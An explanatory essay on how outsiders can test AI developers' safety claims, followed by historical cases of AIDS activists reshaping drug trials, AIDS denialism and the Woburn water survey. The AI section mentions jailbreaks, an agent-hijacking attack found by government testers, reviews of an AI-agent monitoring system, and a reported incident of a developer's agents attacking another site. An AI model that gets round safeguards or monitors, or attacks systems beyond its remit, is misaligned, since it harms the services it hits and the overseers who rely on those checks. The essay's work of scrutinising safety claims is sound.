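# How outsiders challenge AI developers' safety claims without inside access

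## What a safety claim is and what outsiders can use to test it

AI developers tell the public that their systems are safe but keep most of the evidence private. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a system cannot do something dangerous, that a safeguard works, that harm is rare, or that the company followed its own rules. Many of the people who dispute these claims are outsiders, who have no contract with the developer and no right to its internal data. They include academics, advocacy groups, parents and ordinary customers. Outsiders challenged drug companies and polluters in similar ways decades earlier, and there are records of what evidence they obtained and what they could prove with it.

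On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement." "High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and "self-improvement" here means the ability to help build further AI.

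To check that sentence, a reader outside OpenAI can study the scores the company chose to publish, and she can pay for the model and set it research tasks. She cannot rerun a test that OpenAI keeps private, or find out how hard its staff tried to get the best performance out of the model. If the model fails her tasks, that may only mean she prompted it badly, and if it succeeds, OpenAI can answer that a few successes fall short of a threshold that OpenAI itself defines and applies. The sentence may well be true, but she has to take most of it on trust.

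### Four kinds of claim

The sentence about self-improvement is a capability claim, meaning a claim that the model cannot do something. Supporting it takes results from testers who tried hard to make the model succeed, preferably on a version that does not refuse, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On a set of questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, OpenAI found that its earlier model GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30 per cent of the time, which explained an apparent dip in its score. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider with the public version can count refusals too, but cannot see what the model would otherwise have answered. The developer holds nearly all the evidence here, and the outsider's one advantage is that a single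 good demonstration is enough to disprove an unqualified claim that the model cannot do something.

A safeguard claim is a claim that a barrier, such as a filter, stops people from using a particular capability of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said that its final configuration blocked every serious cyber "jailbreak" (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) that its red-teaming campaigns had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a jailbreak that worked universally after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration to confirm this. Testing such a claim requires a determined attack on the exact version that customers get, and outsiders can do much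 of this themselves once the product is on sale. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced an index of this type in December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. Refusal scores don't cover defences outside the model, such as monitoring requests and banning accounts.

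Outcome claims describe what happens in the world, such as that harm is rare or that the product made people safer. One example is the claim that Tesla's Autosteer software cut crashes by 40 per cent. Testing an outcome claim requires a count of harmful events and a measure of total use. These are usually held in different places, since the company has the usage logs while hospitals, police forces and families see the damage. A system card seldom supplies the missing figures. OpenAI printed scores for GPT-5.3-Codex on conversations that it had picked for their difficulty, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so nobody can work out from those scores how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. Partly for this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse-event reporting, a system for collecting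 reports of harm after release.

In a compliance claim, a company says that it followed its own policy. OpenAI made one when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity and wrote that it was activating the safeguards its Preparedness Framework sets for that level. To check such a claim, outsiders can read the policy but not the record of what staff did and when. A careful reader can still sometimes find a contradiction without technical access, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has given such contradictions legal weight.

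### What safety frameworks and system cards contain

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names danger thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability is a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Applying this definition requires someone to decide which targets count as reasonably hardened. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used three benchmarks as proxies for this threshold. The model passed all three, but OpenAI described passing as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution without asserting that the model had reached the threshold.

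That looseness is common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports a review panel's grades for nine developers. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the grades are opinions, but the underlying facts are easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not. The published thresholds are rarely quantitative. The reviewers also objected that developers have made some commitments depend on what competitors do, and that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. Vague or conditional commitments are hard to break, so it is difficult to hold a company to them.

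System cards describe particular models, and they have grown longer. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has chapters on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), users under 18, mental-health conversations, and whether the models obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users. A card's length doesn't show how much of it an outsider can verify. In the February card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on CVE-Bench, a public set of web-hacking challenges, and disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40. An outsider with the right skills could try to repeat that test. The same card gives results from Cyber Range, which OpenAI built internally, and from the biological questions mentioned above, which it wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific and never published. Developers have a good reason to keep test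 questions private, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well by remembering them, but this also means that outsiders see the score and can't run the test themselves.

### Six sources open to outsiders

Published documents are the policies, test reports and executives' statements that the developer itself makes public. They are free and the developer cannot easily disown them, but it also chose what to include.

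Interface access, which engineers call black-box access, means using the product as any customer can and seeing only its inputs and outputs. It works best for testing claims about safeguards. Outsiders can also use it to settle some small factual points, such as whether Codex on a laptop starts with its network connection switched off, as OpenAI states.

The public has two further sources. User-side records are data held by the people who use a system or feel its effects, such as a hospital's patient records or a family's copy of a chatbot conversation. Own measurements are data that outsiders collect themselves, such as a neighbourhood health survey or air monitor readings. Neither requires the developer's consent, and both are useful mainly for testing outcome claims. Their weakness is selection. A family that brings chat logs to a lawyer can show that something terrible happened, but not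 how often it happens.

Compelled records are internal data that a company releases because a law, court, subpoena or regulator requires it. They differ from the summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, which the developers write themselves. A subpoena can require a developer to hand over the emails and test logs on which those summaries are based.

Invited access is inside access that the examined company grants, on terms it can set or withdraw. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, works this way with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's experts received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer, and later attacked the released product. They found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijacking of the agent in an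 attack that worked about half the time. Invited access can therefore reveal serious faults, but it fits a little awkwardly in a list of outsiders' tools because whoever signs the agreement is no longer fully an outsider.

### Who ran the test

"External testing" covers several arrangements, and the differences affect how persuasive a result should be. Most figures in a system card come from the developer's own staff, who know the model best but whose employer wants to release it. Other results come from contractors the developer pays. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its external testers and lets them choose their methods, but its own experts rate the severity of the findings and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. Independent parties take no money from the developer and need no permission to publish. Artificial Analysis, for instance, can score a model's refusals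 without internal access. The UK institute is harder to classify because a government runs it, but it relies on the developer for access to unreleased models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. A paid contractor may evaluate a model very well without ever verifying the claim that the company later publishes about it.

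### What outside evaluators actually received

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and a select few got early or privileged access. Access was usually through a black-box connection to the model. Contracts were confidential and written case by case, and each assessment was a one-off snapshot of a product that kept changing. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in wider access and know the existing terms first-hand.

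The Future of Life Institute compiled the details for each company in late 2025. In the table, "unrestricted version" means a model without refusal training or filters.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early snapshots | No figure | After company review, with possible redaction |
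| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | Unrestricted version | Two to three weeks | Free for tests on the released model; company approval for pre-release work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Black-box, safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Unrestricted version | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redaction |
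| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state academy | Unrestricted version | No figure | Free after release |

The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Much of its other information comes from the companies' answers to a survey, so even the evidence about access relies partly on company statements.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers provides a standard for judging the access described in the table. Signatories agree to give qualified independent evaluators enough time, computing power and information, as well as adequate access to the model. This can include access to its activations and gradients (the numbers inside the network as it runs and learns) and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The unrestricted versions in the table meet that last item, but none of the entries mentions activations or gradients. The code also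 excuses developers that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts, or whose model is already proven comparably safe.

By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still judged that almost no company had obtained genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. No developer earned more than a C+ for risk assessment.

Under pressure, OpenAI then gave outsiders deeper access. Between 21 July and 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two, escorted and using OpenAI's devices, saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact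 sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company said that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November OpenAI published the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these groups may see model checkpoints (saved copies from training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

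This is far more access than a black-box connection gives, but still some way short of an employee's. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently; if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet,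 that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

### Too little data, too little expertise

Outsiders need expertise as well as data to test a safety claim, though arguments over access tend to assume they lack only data. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the details that matter are confidential, often for good reason, and also take an expert to interpret. An outsider can have the data without the expertise, or the expertise without the data. The UK institute, for example, had the skill it needed to attack GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final configuration.

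The reverse happened to three researchers who went into OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They got so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More people and more days would have helped the researchers much more than extra documents.

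Outsiders can acquire expertise without anyone's permission. People without formal credentials can gain what is called lay expertise by studying, organising or living with the problem. AIDS activists in the late 1980s, for example, taught themselves how drug trials work. The researchers who re-examined the influenza drug Tamiflu twenty years later already knew how to read a trial, but they spent years asking its manufacturer for the data.

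## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, known as ACT UP, began in New York in March 1987. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, which its maker priced at $8,000 to $10,000 a year. AZT had serious side effects, and no other HIV drug was close to approval. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had promised to enroll 1,000 patients in its new AIDS trials by January 1987. By April it had enrolled 350, according to sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996).

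ACT UP became famous for theatrical protest. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some lying on the ground with mock tombstones. Members had also written a 35-page handbook on how the agency approves drugs. When a small group met FDA officials two weeks later, they argued for only a handful of their demands, which they understood well. The New York chapter's Treatment and Data Committee did much of the technical work, and some of its members later formed a separate organisation, the Treatment Action Group.

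### The claim about good science

Researchers and regulators claimed that strict trials were the only reliable way to find out whether an AIDS drug worked. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo or older treatment, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Many investigators also wanted patients with similar test results and no history of other treatment, and they sometimes threatened to expel people who took other medicines without permission. They also wanted unproven drugs to be available only through trials. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, argued that if patients could easily get experimental drugs elsewhere, trials would slow down or stop, and future patients would suffer.

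Little of the reasoning behind this was secret. People invited into a trial could read its protocol, the written plan of who may enter and what they will take, and doctors had been arguing about trial design in the journals for years. Interim results were confidential, and only a monitoring board saw them during a trial. But at first the activists mainly lacked competence, and researchers had little reason to listen to them.

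The activists did know some things about patients that the investigators didn't. In 1988 Martin Delaney, who directed the San Francisco advocacy group Project Inform, told the Infectious Diseases Society of America that people were bribing their way into trials, taking other drugs during them, and pooling their pills to share the risk of getting a placebo. By his account, restricting access was ruining the data it was supposed to protect. Delaney may have overstated the problem. Paul Volberding, who led a large AZT trial, said that blood tests on his placebo group showed very little drug sharing. Still, investigators needed honest volunteers, and Delaney had given them a scientific reason to loosen the rules.

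### How activists became credible

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) draws on interviews with activists, researchers and officials to identify four ways in which activists gained credibility. Epstein used "credibility" to mean the ability to win support for a claim and to be accepted as someone entitled to speak about science, whether or not the claim was right.

Activists began by learning the scientific vocabulary. Mark Harrington, a leader of the Treatment and Data Committee, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he found ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single substance and read it about ten times before it made sense. Activists often started with one trial protocol,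 then studied how the drug acted, then the biology of the virus, then the committees that approve trials.

Learning the science took time, and the early results could be poor. Douglas Richman, a virologist who ran AIDS trials, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. He later considered Harrington a sophisticated contributor. Once activists could follow a technical discussion, researchers felt bound by their professional habits to answer them on the merits. Epstein adds that most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, much like the researchers they were arguing with. People without a science degree could learn enough to take part, but it was much easier for those with education and free time.

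The second source of credibility was the activists' claim to speak for patients. A trial fails if too few people enrol or if participants ignore the protocol, and activists persuaded researchers that they knew what patients would accept. They could also bring angry crowds onto the street. This gave them leverage over the researchers that most outsiders never have. Residents who survey their neighbours' health near a polluting plant, for example, have nothing that its owner needs. But the claim to represent patients was weaker than it looked. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later went to medical school, said that she had represented activists, who were only a subset of people with AIDS. Donald Abrams, a gay researcher, asked why activists should speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too.

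Activists also tied moral arguments to methodological ones. They said trials should admit women, drug users and members of ethnic minorities because access to a promising treatment ought to be fair, and because results from a narrow group might not hold for everyone who would eventually take the drug. Researchers who rejected the first argument still had to answer the second. Official records supported the complaint. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 1989, using documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that black and Latino people made up 42 per cent of adult American AIDS patients but only 20 per cent of participants in the NIH's main trial network.

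The activists' last tactic was to take sides in arguments that experts were already having. Outsiders who back a minority view within a profession gain allies with credentials, instead of having to defend a new objection alone. Activists did this most successfully in the dispute over who should be allowed into a trial.

### Who may enter a trial

In 1983, before ACT UP existed, the Yale physician Alvan Feinstein described two schools of thought about clinical trials. The "fastidious" school wanted similar patients and as few complications as possible, because investigators can detect a drug's effect with fewer people when patients vary little. The "pragmatic" school wanted trials that resembled ordinary practice, with patients who were sicker, healthier or already taking other drugs, because doctors would be prescribing the drug to such people. An ethicist repeated the distinction in a 1986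 book. From there it reached John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, and he passed it on to the activists.

The activists had plenty of evidence that the fastidious approach was causing problems. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from a retinal infection, could not enter a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried another one. His roommate was putting off treatment so that he would still qualify for a better trial later. The eligibility rules also hurt the research. Jim Eigo of ACT UP told a meeting of trial specialists in 1990 that one New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found three eligible.

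The investigators worried mainly that other medicines would confuse the result. If some patients were also taking a drug to prevent pneumonia, it would be hard to tell which drug had kept them alive. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, replied that randomisation already deals with this. If a third of all patients take the pneumonia drug when they join, roughly a third of each group will be taking it, so it raises survival about equally in both groups and the comparison remains fair. The trial then measures the effect of adding the new drug to the care that patients really get, which is usually what their doctors want to know. Byar also thought it unwise to exclude people with abnormal laboratory results, because doctors would give them the drug once it was on sale and ought to know beforehand whether they could tolerate it.

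Supporters of fastidious trials had a reasonable argument for strict entry rules. Volberding described a trade-off in which strict rules make a trial more efficient and loose ones make its result apply more widely. Patients in a pragmatic trial vary more, so it generally needs more of them. Those extra patients are easier to recruit when thousands want to join than when a site can find only three.

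Statisticians settled a good part of the argument. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the NIH's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in June 1989 and filled its margins with notes. In many of them she expressed dismay at what the activists had misunderstood, but in others she wondered why the NIH wasn't already doing what they proposed. With the agreement of Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute responsible for the trials, she invited activists to join her statistical working group. Investigators later adopted broader entry criteria, more varied groups of patients and fewer bans on other medicines. According to Epstein, many of these practices were already common in cancer trials. The activists had made the difference in a dispute among experts, which is a smaller achievement than inventing a method but probably a more realistic one for newcomers.

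### What the activists won

The best-known gain was the "parallel track", which Eigo and other New York activists devised. It let patients who could not or would not join a trial get a drug free once it had passed the first stage of safety testing, while the trial of its effectiveness continued. Fauci announced his support in June 1989 and proposed to start with ddI. He had previously shared Cooper's fear that nobody would enrol in trials, but said he had changed his mind.

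Activists also won full voting membership on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the NIH network that ran the trials, and took part in the FDA advisory meetings that consider new drugs. Others joined hospital ethics boards and advisory boards set up by drug companies. These positions gave them a say in which studies received funding, before any patients had enrolled. They were also a form of invited access, and Fauci said openly that the NIH wanted a sense of what patients would accept.

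A less famous success shows more clearly what lay people could contribute to the science. In May 1987 activists asked Fauci to issue guidelines recommending inhaled pentamidine, a drug to prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. He refused because there were no data on whether it worked. The NIH's own trial did not start recruiting until the following June. In the meantime, a New York group founded by people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors ran a study. A consortium of San Francisco physicians ran another, which compared different doses without a placebo. The FDA, which was sceptical, sent staff to the New York group's offices to check its methods and paperwork, so it did not have to take the activists' word for the results. In 1989 it approved the drug, the first it had approved solely on data from community-based research.

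*The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a review of Epstein's book in Times Higher Education, credits Delaney and people like him with changing the culture of drug testing at both the FDA and the NIH. That credit is fair but incomplete. Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal* had been attacking the FDA for years because they wanted less regulation, and Epstein describes a mostly unspoken alliance between them and the activists. ACT UP got a hearing on entry criteria because of its expertise. It is harder to know how much that expertise contributed to faster access, because the FDA was under pressure from several directions on that issue.

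### Experts and everyone else

Activists who learned the science grew apart from those who didn't. Gilbert Elbaz, a sociologist who studied the New York chapter, called the two groups the "lay expert" and the "lay lay" activists. The lay experts sat on committees, read unpublished protocols and knew the researchers by name. Other members resented the easy access that white men in particular had to officials, and some suspected that the committee members had switched sides. These quarrels contributed to formal splits in several cities. The San Francisco chapter split in 1990, and a new group, ACT UP/Golden Gate, took over much of the treatment work.

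Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted the expert activists, but the activists' opinions changed. In 1988 ACT UP's handbook had called it unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. By the mid-1990s nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective treatment existed, and several called their earlier position naive. Some of the most prominent, especially on the East Coast, had moved most of the way back to the fastidious view of trials. A suspicious member could take this as proof of capture, but the activists could equally have changed their minds because they had learned why the rules existed. Delaney's view shifted in a similar way after he ran his own study, without a placebo group, of a drug extracted from a Chinese cucumber. Two participants fell into comas and the FDA investigated. He defended the study, but admitted in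 1990 that getting answers took a lot longer than he had thought.

### AZT and the Concorde trial

The strongest evidence against hurrying came from AZT. Volberding's trial, known as 019, tested the drug on about 1,500 people who had HIV but no symptoms. The monitoring board stopped the trial in August 1989, after participants had been in it for an average of just over a year. By then, 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the low dose and 14 on the high dose. In March 1990 the FDA extended its approval to symptom-free people with low counts of T cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. That increased the number of Americans who might take AZT from about 50,000 to about 600,000.

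British, Irish and French researchers were already running a similar trial called Concorde. After seeing the American results, they continued it but let participants switch to AZT if they wished. They thought a one-year benefit was weak evidence of what would happen once the virus became resistant to the drug. Their full results, published in *The Lancet* in 1994, supported this doubt. They had assigned 1,749 symptom-free people either to take AZT at once or to wait, in most cases until they became ill. After three years, 92 per cent of the first group and 94 per cent of the second were alive, a difference that could have been due to chance, and about 18 per cent of each group had developed AIDS or died.

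Those who took AZT early did have higher T-cell counts throughout. This was a problem for the policy of early approval, because regulators who want a quick decision have to rely on a substitute measure for survival, which was usually T-cell counts. The FDA had approved ddI in 1991 largely on that basis. Concorde did not undermine the original approval of AZT for people who already had AIDS, because 19 patients on placebo had died in the trial behind that decision, compared with only one on the drug.

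Activists share some of the blame for the early enthusiasm. After the 019 trial, Project Inform declared that the result should end criticism of AZT, and suggested that people with healthier immune systems might benefit from starting it too. Martin Hirsch, one of the American trial researchers, said that he and his colleagues would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the results. But the monitoring board and the FDA's advisers, who voted unanimously, had interpreted the data the same way. The activists had learned enough to match the official experts, but this didn't protect them when those experts were wrong. Some activists became more cautious as a result. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to rush through approval of saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug, without a larger trial.

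### AIDS denialism

Other outsiders used much the same methods to defend a disastrous mistake, the belief that HIV does not cause AIDS. Some of these AIDS denialists blame the drugs. Their best-known scientist was Peter Duesberg, a prominent retrovirologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who published his argument in March 1987. One of his allies, the writer John Lauritsen, examined the first large AZT trial for the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper. He pointed out that staff could guess from blood tests who was taking the drug, and suggested that they might have given those patients better care. Unblinding does weaken a trial, but better care is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 deaths to one. Lauritsen was also looking for reasons to reject a drug that could not work if his theory was right.

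The denialists used every route to credibility that Epstein describes. They learned the vocabulary, spoke as or for people with HIV, combined attacks on trial methods with accusations of genocide, and sided with a credentialed dissenter. After the San Francisco split, denialists came to dominate the group that kept the name ACT UP San Francisco, which told people with HIV to refuse antiretroviral drugs. The other group, ACT UP/Golden Gate, eventually renamed itself Survive AIDS to avoid confusion with it.

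In South Africa the same ideas influenced President Thabo Mbeki, who told parliament in 1999 that AZT was dangerously toxic and referred members to what they could read on the internet. The following year he appointed an advisory panel that included Duesberg and other dissenters alongside mainstream scientists. His government held back antiretroviral drugs from public hospitals, including drugs that stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people treated with the number a prompt programme could feasibly have reached, and estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, used the faster rollout in the Western Cape province as her benchmark and estimated about 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both figures depend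 on assumptions about how quickly the rest of the country could have moved, but only very pessimistic assumptions would make the toll small.

The opponents of this policy were also largely lay activists. The Treatment Action Campaign, founded in 1998, taught its members the science of HIV, much as ACT UP had, and took the government to court. In July 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine, a drug that protects newborns, available in public hospitals. Lay people were on both sides, and the harm was so large because one side controlled the health service.

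### Can expertise tell the two groups apart?

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, offered a way to sort good lay contributions from bad in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They wanted to recognise the knowledge of people without credentials, but not to count everyone's opinion on a technical question equally. In their scheme, contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as designing a trial or running a laboratory test, and it can come from experience as well as from a degree. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work, and people acquire it by talking to practitioners for a long time. Collins tested the idea on himself after decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and of the nine specialists who tried to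 identify the real physicist, seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins.

Harrington had neither interactional nor contributory expertise when he gave his first lecture, but after several years on committees he plainly had interactional expertise. The New York pentamidine group had contributory expertise, since it produced data that the FDA accepted. Activists who knew which trials patients would tolerate arguably had it too, because that knowledge improved the design.

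Mbeki fits the scheme fairly well too. Martin Weinel, a colleague of Collins and Evans, argued in 2007 that the president had only "primary source knowledge", which comes from reading technical papers without contact with the people who write them. Papers remain available long after specialists have stopped taking them seriously, and a reader working alone can't easily tell which those are. Unlike Harrington, who had researchers to correct him in person, Mbeki could choose what to read and whom to appoint.

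Collins and Evans's scheme works much less well for Duesberg, who had more contributory expertise in retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs, than any ACT UP member. One can reply that he was no specialist in epidemiology or in treating patients, but that reply depends heavily on where one draws the boundaries of a field, and people will draw them to suit the answer they want. Fluency in a field doesn't guarantee good judgement either, as Project Inform's confidence in early AZT shows. The scheme helps to decide who is worth listening to, but not which of two competent people is right.

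The two groups differed more clearly in how they responded to unwelcome evidence. Treatment activists dropped their blanket opposition to placebos, and some became more cautious about early approval. ACT UP San Francisco continued to tell people not to take antiretroviral drugs even after doctors began prescribing combinations of them widely in 1996 and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half within a year. That fall is very hard to explain if HIV is harmless or if the drugs cause the deaths.

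## Residents who gathered their own evidence in Woburn and Memphis

People who live near a source of pollution lack the leverage that ACT UP had over researchers, but they can still count sick children or photograph a smokestack. In the 1970s families in Woburn, Massachusetts, began to suspect that the city's drinking water was giving their children leukaemia, and they later helped run a health survey to find out. In 2025 residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and their lawyers disputed official statements about the gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Memphis campaigners had an answer within weeks, while researchers were still working on Woburn eighteen years after the suspect wells closed.

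### Anne Anderson's list

Woburn is an industrial city of about 35,000 people north-west of Boston. In the 1960s the city drilled two wells, G and H, which mainly supplied its eastern side. According to Dan Kennedy's *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer*, some officials had warned that the water there would be poor, and residents complained about its smell and taste almost as soon as it reached their taps. The city kept supplying it. In May 1979 state regulators found trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, and several other chemicals in both wells and shut them.

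Anne Anderson's son Jimmy developed leukaemia in 1972, and she kept meeting other local parents whose children had the same rare disease. She suspected the water and began to list the cases, with help from her minister, Bruce Young. In October 1979 Young told the mayor and the press about ten cases in one part of the city over 15 years. Around the same time John Truman, a Boston specialist, told the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) that he had seen six children with leukaemia from one six-block area. Anderson also founded a residents' group, For A Cleaner Environment (FACE).

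State officials investigated with the CDC's help. Parker and Rosen (1981), in *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards*, confirmed that the parents were right about the number of cases. Woburn had 12 cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, compared with the 5.3 that national rates predicted, and the rate in the eastern part was at least seven times higher than expected. Interviewers then questioned the parents of the 12 children and of 24 healthy ones, but found nothing that distinguished the two groups. Half of the healthy children lived close to a sick child and so probably drank the same water, which made them a poor comparison for testing the wells. Nobody knew what had been in the water before May 1979 either. Parker and Rosen concluded that their findings neither supported nor refuted a link with the wells.

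The excess of cases could still have been due to chance. If the true average is 5.3, the probability of seeing 12 or more cases is about 0.8 per cent. But Massachusetts has 351 cities and towns. If they were all the size of Woburn and nothing in them raised the risk, about three would still show an excess this large over the same period, and parents there would notice it too. Woburn's excess was more suspicious because the sick children lived mainly on the side of the city that got the contaminated water.

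### The telephone survey

Stephen Lagakos and Marvin Zelen, statisticians at the Harvard School of Public Health, agreed to work with the residents. Between April and September 1982, volunteers telephoned 3,257 households and asked about pregnancies and childhood illnesses going back to 1960. Members of FACE helped to train the 235 active interviewers. The researchers tried to keep the interviewers from knowing which part of the city they were calling. They identified the leukaemia cases from hospital and state records rather than from the calls.

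They also had monthly estimates, which Parker and Rosen had lacked, of which areas received water from wells G and H. State engineers had produced these by modelling the city's pipes. The researchers gave each child an exposure score by adding up the share of the household's water that came from the wells each year. A child whose home got half its water from the wells for two years, and a quarter for a third year, would score 1.25. Peter Murphy, who later analysed the pipes again for *Exposure to Wells G and H in Woburn*, broadly agreed with the engineers.

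Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, related the scores to leukaemia with a standard model:

rate of leukaemia = ordinary rate × e^(a·x)

The ordinary rate is that of unexposed Woburn children of the same age and year of birth, x is the child's exposure, and a measures how much exposure matters, with zero meaning that the water makes no difference. In the simplest version, x is 1 for a child who ever lived where the wells supplied water and 0 for any other child. The estimate of a was then 1.11, meaning exposed children developed leukaemia at about three times the rate of the others (e^1.11 = 3.03). Lagakos and colleagues also found associations between exposure and deaths around birth since 1970, some birth defects, and kidney and lung disorders.

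### Biased reporting and other objections

The journal printed five commentaries with the paper. The harshest was *Comment* (1986) by the Harvard epidemiologist Brian MacMahon, who asked why the researchers had accepted interviewers from leukaemia families, some of whom were suing over the water. Six of the volunteers came from such families. The telephone interviews were also open to recall bias, because after three years of news about the wells, parents in East Woburn might have remembered illnesses that parents elsewhere forgot.

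Lagakos and colleagues had expected this charge and made several checks. They dropped the interviews by the six family members and got virtually the same results although, as MacMahon pointed out, six interviewers out of 235 were never likely to change much. They also looked at years when the wells were not pumping. If East Woburn parents were just more inclined to report problems, they should have reported more for those years too, but the rates of pregnancy problems on the two sides of the city were similar. The researchers also sought medical records for 96 reported disorders. They obtained records for 66 and confirmed 62 of those, with no important difference in errors between exposed and unexposed areas.

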